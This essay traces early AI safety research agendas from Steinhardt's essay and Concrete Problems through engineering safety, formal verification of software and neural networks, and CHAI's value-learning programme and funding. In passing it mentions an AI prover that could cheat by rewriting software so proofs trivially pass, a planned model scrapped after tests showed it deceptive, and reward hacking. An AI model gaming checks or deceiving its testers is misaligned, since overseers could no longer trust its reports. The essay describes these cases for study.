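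| Side effects | Implied by too narrow a goal | Main problem | New as a separate problem |
| Reward hacking | Absent | Main problem | New |
| Scalable oversight | Overlaps with weak supervision | Main problem | New, with some overlap |
| Safe exploration | Only a remark that fast learning may rule out trial and error | Main problem | New |

Steinhardt had described cyber-attacks in detail, but Concrete Problems covers them only in one line on the abuse of AI and a footnote about a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" system. The small role of transparency is more surprising, because Olah, who shared lead authorship with Amodei, was known for his work on visualizing neural networks. The paper lists transparency, along with privacy, fairness and security, as an urgent and promising topic outside its scope.

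### Was the essay a precursor?

*Concrete Problems* (2016) cites Steinhardt's essay twice. The first citation is for the claim that accidents occur in almost any engineering discipline but may be particularly important to address in AI, which is close to Steinhardt's division between ordinary and extra precautions. The second lists the essay among the informal posts that inspired parts of the paper, without identifying which parts came from Steinhardt. Christiano's contribution is easier to trace because, according to a footnote, the discussion of learning from occasional rewards draws heavily on one of his posts.

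The pages on distribution shift reflect Steinhardt's technical interests. They describe how to estimate a model's error rate without labels by assuming that certain errors are independent, as in the family example, and cite a 2016 paper on the subject by Steinhardt and Percy Liang. Liang had also commented on a draft of the essay. But this connects the section to Steinhardt's research in general, and he could have contributed it without writing the essay.

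Amodei did not mention the essay when he described the paper's origins in an interview published that August (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). He recalled speech recognisers that did very well on clear American speech and terribly on other accents. When he looked for research on such failures, he found it scattered across separate parts of the machine learning literature. He had also read Bostrom and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, and found their work thought-provoking but too far from existing systems. He and his co-authors wrote for what he called the "middle space" between that work and the machine learning research.

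Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, had been discussing these questions with Steinhardt since at least 2013. On 27 October that year, the two of them and Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. According to the transcript hosted by Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky opened the meeting by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy. A summary of the disagreements, which MIRI (2014) published with the participants' approval, records Steinhardt's view that logical methods were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI and that statistical ones could be very robust. He and Amodei also thought that academics could start work on a problem from a description in plain English, while Yudkowsky believed that MIRI would have to solve half or more of it first. Three years after the meeting, *Concrete Problems* did roughly what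 Amodei and Steinhardt had recommended, with long descriptions in prose and suggestions for experiments.

Some of the essay's ideas also appear in the transcript. Steinhardt asked Yudkowsky why he saw values as so different from beliefs. Yudkowsky answered that reality "bites back" against a false belief but not against a wrong value, and Steinhardt soon put it in his own terms, saying that information about the world does not "trickle up" to values. He was already using the term "weakly supervised", though for abstract concepts in general. Twenty months later, he argued in the essay that knowledge and values are fundamentally asymmetric. The essay cites Yudkowsky only on how easily an AI could gain power.

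Steinhardt also told MIRI that he was more excited about value learning than about its work on how an AI could trust its own formal proofs. He had heard one version of the problem from Christiano, about how an AI with unlimited computing power could acquire a reward function that it doesn't know. In his own version, one of two agents had to learn the other's goal by interacting with it. This closely resembles CIRL, but the resemblance is the only evidence of a connection.

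On one point, Steinhardt and Amodei seem to have moved towards Yudkowsky. He had described an AI that makes people happy by making them smile and later, when it has more power, covers the universe with smiling faces. They found this kind of failure implausible, since an AI with such a crude view of happiness would hardly function. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiling and being happy, and that its programmers would have misunderstood the goal they gave it. The robot that pours away bleach fails in much the same way on a smaller scale, because in both cases a sign of success stops indicating success once a machine pursues it for its own sake. "Concrete Problems", which Steinhardt and Amodei co-wrote in 2016, describes this sort of failure as possibly "a deep and general problem".

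The essay is therefore only partly a precursor to *Concrete Problems*. It publicly made the engineering argument for safety research a year earlier, and *Concrete Problems* acknowledged it. But four of the five directions, all except strategic assessment, appear in the records from 2013 and early 2014, and both documents seem to have come out of the same long-running conversations.

### The list in later agendas

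Hendrycks and colleagues published a new roadmap in 2021, partly in response to hazards from recent large models. Two of its four authors, Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also worked on *Concrete Problems*. The roadmap divides safety research into withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering AI systems, and reducing the hazards of deployment. Steering includes value learning and the gaming of imperfect goals. The deployment section returns to two subjects that the 2016 paper had set aside, proposing the use of machine learning to defend computer systems and to help institutions make better decisions. Steinhardt had a similar aim in wanting people to study and plan for AI-assisted attacks, but the roadmap also proposes using AI for defence.

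*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), written by researchers from several countries after a conference in Singapore, covers nearly everything on Steinhardt's list. It sorts research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Assessment includes forecasting the effects of AI on society, much as Steinhardt had proposed under strategic assessment. Development ranges from specifying what a system should do to verifying that it does it. Russell was among the contributors, but by 2025 these ideas had so many advocates that the overlap is poor evidence of the essay's influence. The Consensus's emphasis on control after deployment goes beyond anything in Steinhardt's five directions, which are mostly about understanding a system and getting its goals right beforehand.

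## Safety statements from engineering and formal methods

Engineers who build autopilots and power plants have long had to control systems after deployment. Four documents from 2015 and 2016 apply these engineers' methods to AI.

### Five risks and four questions

Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Eric Horvitz, then director of Microsoft's research lab in Redmond, published *Rise of Concerns about AI* in 2015. They doubted that an AI could set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing ever better versions of itself, because the idea conflicts with what computer scientists know about the limits of learning and reasoning algorithms. They still wanted research on loss of control, even if the risk was very small and far off, but urged colleagues to concentrate on five classes of nearer-term risk.

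Bugs include the difficulty of guaranteeing that a learned system will behave properly in unforeseen situations. On cyberattacks, Steinhardt described AI as a weapon, whereas Dietterich and Horvitz worried mostly about AI as a target. An attacker could, for example, change a system's behaviour by tampering with its training data. Dietterich and Horvitz named another class after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broom carries water until the house floods. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible does not want it to drive at 125 miles per hour. Shared autonomy covers handovers between people and machines, which have contributed to airline accidents when pilots took over from an autopilot and misunderstood the situation. The remaining class is the effect of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

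For unforeseen situations, they proposed a second process that watches the system, checks its actions against the designer's core intentions, and intervenes or raises an alarm. This monitor needs its own statement of those intentions. If it checked only the speed limit, it would stop the car at 125 miles per hour, but not a car that keeps to the limit and cuts across a playground.

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2015) is the long companion to FLI's research priorities, on which Daniel Dewey, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark had worked. It sorts technical research by the way in which a system can fail:

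| Area | Question in the survey | One research topic |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Proving properties of a system that repeatedly modifies itself |
| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | Predicting how learned concepts carry over to radically new situations |
| Security | "How can I prevent unauthorized access?" | Detecting intrusions with machine learning |
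| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" | Passing control of a vehicle between software and driver |

Verification does not guarantee validity. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can still be harmful, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is the wrong requirement. The survey's example of a wrong ψ is requiring a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the floor holds 100 grams of dust, a robot that cleans it once collects 100 grams. If the robot then empties its container onto the floor and cleans up again nine times, it collects 1,000 grams in total. No proof can rule out such mistakes in general, since nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" against which to check ψ. Russell nevertheless made "provably beneficial" AI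 his aim at Berkeley.

Learning makes verification itself harder. Statistical theory does offer guarantees for learned models, but *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* describes the necessary sample sizes as prohibitive. The simplest textbook case shows why. If a learner picks one of N possible models and that model fits all its training examples, then

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ))

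examples are enough to keep its error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. For an error rate of 0.1%, the formula gives about 22 billion labelled examples. Networks of this size often do well with far fewer, but then this theorem does not vouch for them. It also assumes that the system will meet the same distribution in use as in training.

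### Varshney's definition of safety

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, mainly challenges that assumption in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). He defines safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty for harmful events. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty means that the probabilities are unknown because of a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle obtain. He does not count small annoyances as harm.

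Machine learning usually minimises the average error over m training examples,

(1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

where h is the model, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its correct label and L the penalty for a wrong answer. Varshney accepts that this deals with risk, but it leaves out uncertainty. The examples may come from the wrong distribution, or include almost nothing from some rare part of the right one. L may also have little to do with human costs. In a car's obstacle detector, a simple count of errors treats a missed pedestrian and a needless stop as equally bad.

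An average error rate is also less informative for a model that people use only a few times. A model with a 1% error rate will almost certainly be wrong between 0.9% and 1.1% of the time over a million clicks on a news site, but a doctor who uses it on five patients will see either no errors or an error rate of at least 20%. Varshney therefore argues that minimising average error is enough for low-stakes applications with plenty of data, such as choosing the top story on a web portal, but not for consequential ones, such as diagnosis, loans and prison sentences.

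He then takes four strategies from other branches of engineering. Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when airship builders avoid hydrogen. The counterpart in machine learning is to use interpretable models and exclude features that do not cause the outcome. If the obstacle detector has learned to detect pedestrians only near painted crossings, an engineer who can see this can remove the dependence. Unlike an airship without hydrogen, though, an interpretable model becomes safer only if somebody notices the problem.

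Safety reserves correspond to building a bridge for more than its expected load. Varshney writes θ for whatever the designer does not know, and compares a model's risk R(h, θ) with R*(θ), the lowest risk possible if θ were known. One version of the strategy picks the model with the smallest value of

max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

Suppose θ is the weather and two detectors make the following numbers of errors per 1,000 images:

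| | Clear | Fog | Average with 5% fog | Largest excess over the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 1 | 20 | 1.95 | 15 |
| Detector B | 3 | 6 | 3.15 | 2 |
| Best possible | 1 | 5 | | |

Ordinary training would favour A, and a safety reserve favours B. The reserve protects only against conditions the designer thought to include, so neither number accounts for snow.

Under the strategy of safe fail, a system stays safe when it stops working, like a train whose brakes engage if the driver lets go of a dead man's switch. A model can decline to answer and pass the case to a person. It usually does this when an input lies close to the boundary between two answers, but Varshney warns that this distance means little where the model had no training data. He would always send rare combinations of features to a person. Handing over to a person works better in a hospital than on a motorway,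 where a driver who needs five seconds to take over at 30 metres per second has already travelled 150 metres. That driver will be in the same position as the airline pilots that Dietterich and Horvitz described.

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core system, such as audits, training and warnings. For machine learning, Varshney suggests software that helps non-specialists avoid mistakes, and open code and data that outsiders can inspect. Varshney's *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, from later in 2016, applies the same framework to physical systems, decision-making and data products.

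### Verifying a car's obstacle detector

Varshney's strategies make harm less likely but do not prove that it cannot happen. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked what such a proof would require. They worked at Berkeley, like Russell, and wrote the paper for a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University. Their revised version of October 2017 cites Dietterich and Horvitz as well as *Concrete Problems*.

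A verifier takes a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. It outputs yes if S satisfies Φ in E. Otherwise it outputs no, typically with a counterexample, a run of the system in which Φ fails. Seshia and colleagues describe five challenges and propose a principle for each, mostly with examples from driving. For a car with a neural network that detects obstacles, Φ could be that the car, while moving, stays at least 2 metres from every object.

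The environment is the first difficulty, because nobody can list everything that might matter in rush-hour traffic. Verifiers often handle this uncertainty by assuming the environment can do anything within broad limits. But if pedestrians may leap in any direction at any moment, the verifier will find a possible collision on every street. Seshia and colleagues instead propose working out which assumptions are sufficient to guarantee Φ, having the car check them as it drives, and gathering data on how people behave.

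For instance, suppose the car's sensors reach 50 metres, it takes half a second to react, and it can brake at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road. At a speed of v metres per second, it can stop 2 metres short of a stationary obstacle if it sees the obstacle from a distance of

0.5v + v²/16 + 2

metres. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that is 37 metres. If rain halves the braking force, the distance rises to 62 metres, more than the sensors cover. A car that monitors the road surface can detect that its assumption has failed and slow to 17.7 metres per second, at which 50 metres is enough again. The proof also depends on the network reporting every obstacle within range, and this is much harder to monitor. The car can measure rain, but it cannot count the obstacles it has overlooked.

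Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying what the whole car should do, as Φ does, rather than what the detector should do. They also want specifications that measure how well the car does, because a yes-or-no result fits poorly with the numerical rewards of machine learning.

The network is hard to model, especially if it keeps learning on the road. The proposed remedy is to replace it in the proof with a simpler description, for example that it reports an obstacle at 50 metres with a probability of at least 99.9%, and to carry the remaining uncertainty through the rest of the proof. Explaining the network's predictions would help produce such descriptions.

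The verifier also needs enough computing power and good search methods. To help with the search, the paper suggests generating random test scenes under constraints. Every scene must be possible (pedestrians cannot float, for example), and the scenes should resemble real ones and vary. The software could then look for the scene in which the car comes closest to an object, and engineers could add scenes where the car fails to the training data.

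The last challenge is to build a system that is correct from the start. Training can alternate with a search for counterexamples until the search finds no more, but Seshia and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for driving. They would combine it with checks while the car is driving and a simple, verified backup. When an assumption fails, the backup takes over from the complicated software and, for example, stops the car. Unlike Varshney's reject option, this does not require an attentive driver, although stopping in a tunnel may not be safe.

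### Why specification is the hard part

Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and they do not offer one. A designer could describe a pedestrian as an upright shape with two legs, but that excludes a person in a wheelchair and includes a shop-window dummy. Every change made to fix such cases creates new exceptions. The description would also have to be in terms of pixels, because the network receives nothing else. In practice, designers use thousands of pictures that people have labelled. This works for training, but the examples do not define the right answer for a new picture, and a proof needs a statement that covers every picture. Transcription, Steinhardt's example, has the same problem. Two careful listeners may write down a mumbled sentence differently, and no formula determines which of them is right.

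A specification for the whole car doesn't have to define "pedestrian", because a collision depends only on positions and speeds. But a car that keeps 2 metres from every object will brake for a drifting plastic bag, and a designer who wants to exempt plastic bags has to define them. The approach also works only if the harm shows up in something measurable outside the learned component. A transcription program has no equivalent of a collision, because its only output is the transcript. The same is true of most tasks people give language models.

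### Software proofs in 2026

For ordinary software, the proofs used to take most of the work. The standard success story was seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. The example also appears in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a shorter version of the FLI survey.

AI has sharply reduced that cost, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) demonstrates. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed software random data to see whether it crashes. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A program turns each test into a theorem stating that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled code finishes normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude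 writes a proof, and an independent program called Rocq checks it. Nobody needs to read the proof, which typically runs to about 600,000 lines. If Claude finds a bug, it patches the software and proves the theorem for the new version. Claude could cheat by rewriting the software so that it trivially cannot crash, so the procedure penalises patches and people audit them.

The results cover 239 tests from 123 open-source libraries, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs. It took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes another project, in which AI agents helped verify xv6, a small operating system. The core of xv6 has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million, or about 240 per line of code. The project found 11 bugs in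 xv6 and one in the mathematical model of the processor. An error in that model is a false φ, and a proof that relied on it could be valid but still wrong about a real chip.

Lim and colleagues show that ψ is a problem too. In their example, a library lets a program open a block of data, read from it in portions and close it. The fuzz test reads only once, and it provably never crashes. But the library checks each request against the size of the whole block instead of what is left, so a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a block of 64 will run 16 bytes past the end. Lim and colleagues propose tests that cover every permitted sequence of calls, and have published such tests for 29 libraries as a challenge to AI provers. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, agree in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that easier proofs have moved the bottleneck to specifications and assumptions.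 Still, "never crashes" is a useful property for almost any program, whereas no property that simple captures what an obstacle detector should do.

### Proofs about neural networks

Verification of neural networks has advanced much less. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) call it an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, their report on the field's annual contest. Eleven teams entered, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

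Most image tasks in the contest avoid the question of what a pedestrian or a road sign is. They start from one picture x that the network classifies correctly, and ask whether the answer stays the same for every picture x′ with

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

This property is precise but covers only images close to one given image. Tasks with few inputs allow broader statements. The networks in one long-running benchmark on aircraft collisions have five inputs, so a designer can write rules about ranges of physical quantities.

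Many of the tools work by calculating bounds. Take a tiny network whose inputs a and b both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and whose output is

1 − max(0, a − b) − max(0, b − a)

Suppose the output must stay above 0.7. Each "max" term lies between 0 and 0.2, so simple bounds show only that the output is at least 0.6. The tool can then split the problem into two cases. If a is at least b, the second term is 0 and the output is at least 0.8. The same bound holds in the other case, so the proof is complete. But each split can double the number of cases, and 50 splits can produce about a million billion cases. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines tighter bounds with more selective splitting.

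The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks change only a single pixel. For vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, the benchmark's organisers cut the networks to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters because larger ones would be too hard. These networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Language models have billions of parameters. Two researchers used Claude to write the second-placed tool in two months, so AI can help here as well. But a proof that a bug-free program stays within its memory can usually follow an identifiable reason why it does, whereas a trained network comes with no such account of why it gives the right answer.

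Even complete success would not address distribution shift. One of the traffic-sign networks correctly classifies 96% of German signs, 88% of Belgian signs and 82% of Chinese signs. All 45 properties in that benchmark concern small changes to pictures of the German ones.

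## What the Berkeley proposals asked for

Verification requires someone to state what a system should do, which nobody can do for most tasks. Russell's group at Berkeley planned to have the machine learn what it should do from people instead. The Future of Life Institute's page *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* gives the summary and technical abstract of Russell's 2015 project, for which the institute recommended $342,727 in funding. Neither that page nor Open Philanthropy's page on CHAI's launch grant is a full research proposal.

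### The 2015 project

According to the abstract, a machine's better decision-making helps people when the machine shares their objective and may harm them when it does not. Russell proposed to create a mathematical framework for studying this problem, and to develop and test methods for aligning a machine's values with people's. The methods had to cover both explicit and implicit values. A penalty of 50 points for a broken vase is explicit, because an engineer can read the number and change it. The value is implicit if a robot has only learned to steer around vases, since it may contain no such number.

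Another objective was to understand how the loss to the human depends on the degree of alignment and on the machine's capability. Suppose the vase is worth 50 points to the owner of the household robot, but the robot gives it a lower value. The safe route takes six minutes. A more capable robot also finds the four-minute route through the vase, and a still more capable one finds a route that takes one minute and breaks the vase too. The owner then loses the following number of points, compared with the safe route:

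| Robot's value for the vase | Finds only the safe route | Also finds the four-minute route | Also finds the one-minute route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 48 | 45 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A value of 3 is accurate enough for the middling robot but not for the most capable one. With a value of 10, which is still wrong by 40 points, the owner loses nothing. The loss therefore does not rise smoothly with the error, and testing a weak robot gives little information about a strong one with the same values.

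The remaining objective concerned the limits of human and machine thinking. People fail to do many things they would like to do, and the project summary points out that our failure to cure cancer is no evidence that we don't care about it. Suppose a robot's owner has left a broken boiler alone for a week, and the robot initially thinks there is a 50% chance that she wants it fixed and a 50% chance that she doesn't mind. If she knew how to repair it, she would do so with a probability of 90% if she wanted it fixed and 10% if she didn't mind. A robot that assumes she knows how will conclude that there is only a 10% chance she wants it fixed. If it gives her just a 5% chance of knowing how, its estimate will be 49%, almost the same as before.

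The machine has limits too, which explains the word "metareasoning" in the project's title. Rational metareasoning means deciding how long to think. Suppose the robot has a plan for tidying the room and loses one point for every minute it spends thinking or moving. If a minute of thought has a 50% chance of finding a plan that is three minutes faster, the expected saving is 1.5 points, which is more than the one point lost, so the robot should think. If a second minute has only a 20% chance of another such saving, the expected saving is 0.6 points, so the robot should start tidying. In practice the robot has to estimate these chances, which also takes time. Bounded optimality, a related idea, means looking for the program that performs best on the available hardware. Such a program may settle for an imperfect decision when a perfect one would take too long to compute, for example when the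 baby is heading for the stairs.

The project centered on a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension" of IRL, which became CIRL. The extension had to account for people's varying motivations and for the different actions available to humans and machines. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, lists the CIRL paper among the project's publications.

### The plan for a center

The launch grant was $5,555,550 over five years. Russell led the center, with seven co-investigators and collaborators. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan worked on robots at Berkeley, Tom Griffiths was a psychologist there, and the other four were computer scientists at Cornell and the University of Michigan. Open Philanthropy named four possible topics:

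- learning values from several kinds of evidence, including text and video, for example through IRL
- values that depend on partly observable and partly defined terms, such as "health" and "death"
- the structure of human values, given that people are inconsistent and have limited powers of thought
- conceptual questions about ideal value systems, trade-offs between people, and whether values stay stable over time

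Terms that are only partly observable raise a different problem from terms that are only partly defined. Suppose the robot looks after its owner's grandmother and its reward depends on her health. It can see her walk and eat but can't see her blood pressure, so her health is only partly observable, and a better sensor would help. Now suppose a medicine would add a year to her life but leave her too drowsy to garden. People who know all the facts may still disagree about whether it would make her healthier, because health is also only partly defined, and no sensor can settle that. The robot would give her the medicine if it defined health as length of life, but not if it defined health as waking hours.

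The stability of values matters because a machine can influence them. If the grandmother's favourite activity is gardening, which requires a lot of help, a robot that aims to satisfy her wishes could save itself work by getting her hooked on television.

Open Philanthropy made the grant mostly to help build the field of AI safety. It expected the center to attract new researchers, give existing ones more time to work on the subject, and help establish it within machine learning. It also considered Russell more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. None of these reasons depends on CIRL being the right approach.

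### What became of the topics

CHAI's progress reports let readers compare the plan with the work. Because the center wrote them, they are better evidence of what it studied than of how much the results mattered. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) covers the first four years and features 14 outputs, some of them groups of papers. Later reports and announcements show which topics lasted.

| Topic | Planned in | Later work | Outcome |
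|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical framework | 2015 | CIRL, then assistance games | The center's central idea |
| Methods for learning values | 2015 and 2016 | Learning from demonstrations, physical corrections and imperfect reward functions | Large body of work, but little of it on text or video |
| Alignment, capability and loss | 2015 | Studies of when a robot should obey | Some work; broader questions still open in 2020 |
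| Human limits and inconsistency | 2015 and 2016 | Models of how people choose and make mistakes | Large body of work |
| Machine limits and metareasoning | 2015 | A few papers | Minor topic |
| Partly defined terms | 2016 | None of the 14 outputs | Faded as a separate topic |
| Trade-offs between people | 2016 | Work on combining preferences, from 2018 | Grew |
| Stability of values | 2016 | Papers on changing preferences, from 2022 | Grew later |

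One method requires no observation of human behaviour. Russell describes a 2019 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues on inferring preferences from the state of the world, which people have already shaped. Suppose the household robot arrives for its first day and finds a vase in the middle of a busy living room. A vase that nobody cares about has a 10% chance of breaking each month, and one that people look after has a 1% chance. If this vase has stood there unbroken for a year, the probability that someone looks after it rises from 50% to about 76%, which gives the robot a reason to avoid it before meeting the owner.

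Work on trade-offs between people built on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which showed that, under certain conditions, a fair-minded planner should maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. A 2018 paper by Nishant Desai, Andrew Critch and Russell extended the theorem to people with different beliefs. Suppose two parents want the robot to prepare different outings for Saturday. The mother thinks there is an 80% chance of rain, and the father thinks there is a 20% chance. Under a coin toss, each expects to get their way half the time. If the robot instead follows the mother when it rains and the father when it stays dry, each expects to get their way 80% of the time, so both prefer this deal. Oddly, though, the deal shifts power towards whoever predicts better, and the other parent may resent that on Saturday.

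The stability of values took longer to become a research topic. Russell acknowledged in 2020 that the basic version of the theory assumed fixed preferences and could therefore produce machines that freely modify those preferences. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) lists a paper on estimating and penalising the changes recommender systems cause in users' preferences. In 2024 CHAI announced another paper, on reward functions that change and that an AI can influence.

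Metareasoning did less well, although it was named in the 2015 title. In 2020 Russell still listed extending bounded optimality to assistance games as an open question, and only one of the papers in the 2023 report has "metareasoning" in its title. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) still invited posters on bounded rationality. Recent work on asking for help involves a similar trade-off, because getting advice takes time, as thinking does. CHAI's *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025) describes a benchmark in which a system must learn when to act alone and when to call an expert. A related study tested whether asking for help reduces the harm when a system pursues the wrong goal in unfamiliar surroundings. CHAI summarises the result as "mostly yes", but adds that the methods have substantial weaknesses.

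The center also did prominent work that neither plan had mentioned. Its researchers found a simple strategy for beating Go programs that normally outplay any human. Russell called the strategy silly, and no person would fall for it. This result has more to do with Steinhardt's complaint about fragile models than with learning human values.

It is harder to show from this record that researchers outside CHAI adopted the central idea. Russell wrote in 2020 that AI researchers were unlikely to abandon fixed objectives until there was convincing evidence that the new approach could replace them in practice. The reports show that CIRL led to a long series of papers, but CHAI members wrote most of the ones the reports describe.

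Russell has since come to regret the term "alignment". The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* recounts his October 2026 interview, given after OpenAI scrapped a planned model that tests had shown to be deceptive. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, he said that people take alignment to mean building machines that know exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. His earlier statements were already close to this view. The 2015 abstract treated alignment as a matter of degree, and a year later he told Kumar that "we don't have to know what we want", because a request is only evidence of what the person wants.

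### A place to train researchers

When the center opened, Russell said he hoped to find excellent PhD students and postdocs and to start training the people who would continue the work (quoted in Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*). About 20 PhD students and five undergraduates had already taken part in a graduate course on human-compatible AI in spring 2016, and Kumar reports that weekly group meetings followed.

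Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors would think the center had a reasonably good reputation. The spending target was ambitious because the launch grant averaged only $1.1 million a year. Russell also had $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, but it was spread over ten years, and he had already committed, or would soon commit, most of his other funding. Open Philanthropy's grant page does not record whether the forecast came true.

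Later grants suggest that the funder was satisfied. Open Philanthropy more than doubled its support when it renewed the grant in January 2021, and the new grant alone averaged $2.4 million a year. The renewal came more than four years after the launch, so it doesn't show what the center was spending in 2018. Other grants went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that hires staff and buys equipment for CHAI. The foundation Good Ventures also publishes some of the grants, including a small supplement in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. The money for interns was originally $500,000, but Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* gives a higher amount after an update in May 2025.

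| Date | Amount | Recipient and purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | CHAI, launch | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2019 | $200,000 over two years | CHAI, graduate students and postdocs | Good Ventures |
| November 2019 | $705,000 over two years | BERI, machine learning researchers and other support for CHAI | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | $11,955,246 over five years (amount updated in 2024) | CHAI, research and student training | Open Philanthropy |
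| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | BERI, computing cluster for CHAI | Open Philanthropy |
| After February 2022 | $1,050,000 over two years | BERI, stipends, software and computing for CHAI interns | Longterm Wiki |

These grants total about $20.6 million, or 60 times the 2015 project grant. This excludes two earlier grants to BERI, from July 2017 and January 2019.

By 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators and around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, including about 25 PhD students. Its annual workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it took place online. CHAI counted more than 200 participants in 2024 and planned to invite about 250 people in 2026. Slightly over half of the 2020 participants said the workshop had led them to change their work significantly. However, the organisers had chosen that year's participants on the recommendation of earlier ones, so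 they were probably more receptive than most researchers.

The careers of former members are stronger evidence. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) names people who left within 18 months for DeepMind, MIT, Stanford, Cornell Tech, Oregon State University and the self-driving car company Cruise. According to CHAI's *Our People*, others went to OpenAI and to METR, which evaluates AI models. Adam Gleave founded the research organisation FAR AI, and Dan Hendrycks, lead author of the 2021 roadmap that Steinhardt co-wrote, directs the Center for AI Safety. Steinhardt is now a Berkeley professor and a CHAI affiliate.

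A list of CHAI's alumni does not show that the center changed what they did. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author of the CIRL paper, began his PhD in 2013, three years before CHAI opened. Dorsa Sadigh, a co-author of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, came from another Berkeley lab and had started even earlier. There is better evidence that CHAI influenced Jaime Fernández Fisac, now at Princeton, whose interest in its work began when he attended Russell's 2016 course, according to Russell. Shah was studying programming languages before he switched to AI safety and joined CHAI in 2017. He had already decided the work was important, but the center gave him a place to do it, and he later joined DeepMind's safety team.

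## How cooperative inverse reinforcement learning works

CHAI's central idea grew out of dissatisfaction with IRL, which infers a reward function from what a person does. A robot could watch its owner, use IRL to work out what she wants, and act on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell's 2015 grant helped to fund, describes two flaws in this plan.

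One problem is easy to fix. A robot that watches people in the morning will infer that they want coffee. If it adopts their reward function as its own, it will want coffee for itself and may take the last cup. The robot should instead have one fixed objective, to maximise the human's reward, and use what it learns to pursue that objective better.

The other flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person does each task in the most efficient way, as if nobody were watching, but this is often a poor way to teach. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has stayed on the hot plate too long. A good teacher would explain the steps, open the cupboard and let the robot try, even if its first few cups were bad. Standard IRL doesn't allow for this, because the robot only watches and the person doesn't try to teach it.

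### The game

CIRL therefore treats the human and the robot as two players on the same team. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the game as

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

The household robot and the vase can illustrate each part:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the living room |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible situations | Where the toys, vase, owner and robot are |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | Actions open to the human and the robot | Walk, pick something up, wait |
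| T | Probability of each next situation, given the current one and both actions | A vase that the robot hits will probably fall |
| Θ | Possible reward parameters; only the human sees the true one, θ | The vase is worth 3 points or 3,000 |
| R | Reward for a situation and a pair of actions, given θ | 10 per toy, −1 per minute, minus the vase's worth if it breaks |
| P₀ | Starting probabilities for the situation and θ, which both players know | Each value of the vase has a 50% chance |
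| γ | Discount for later rewards | Close to 1 |

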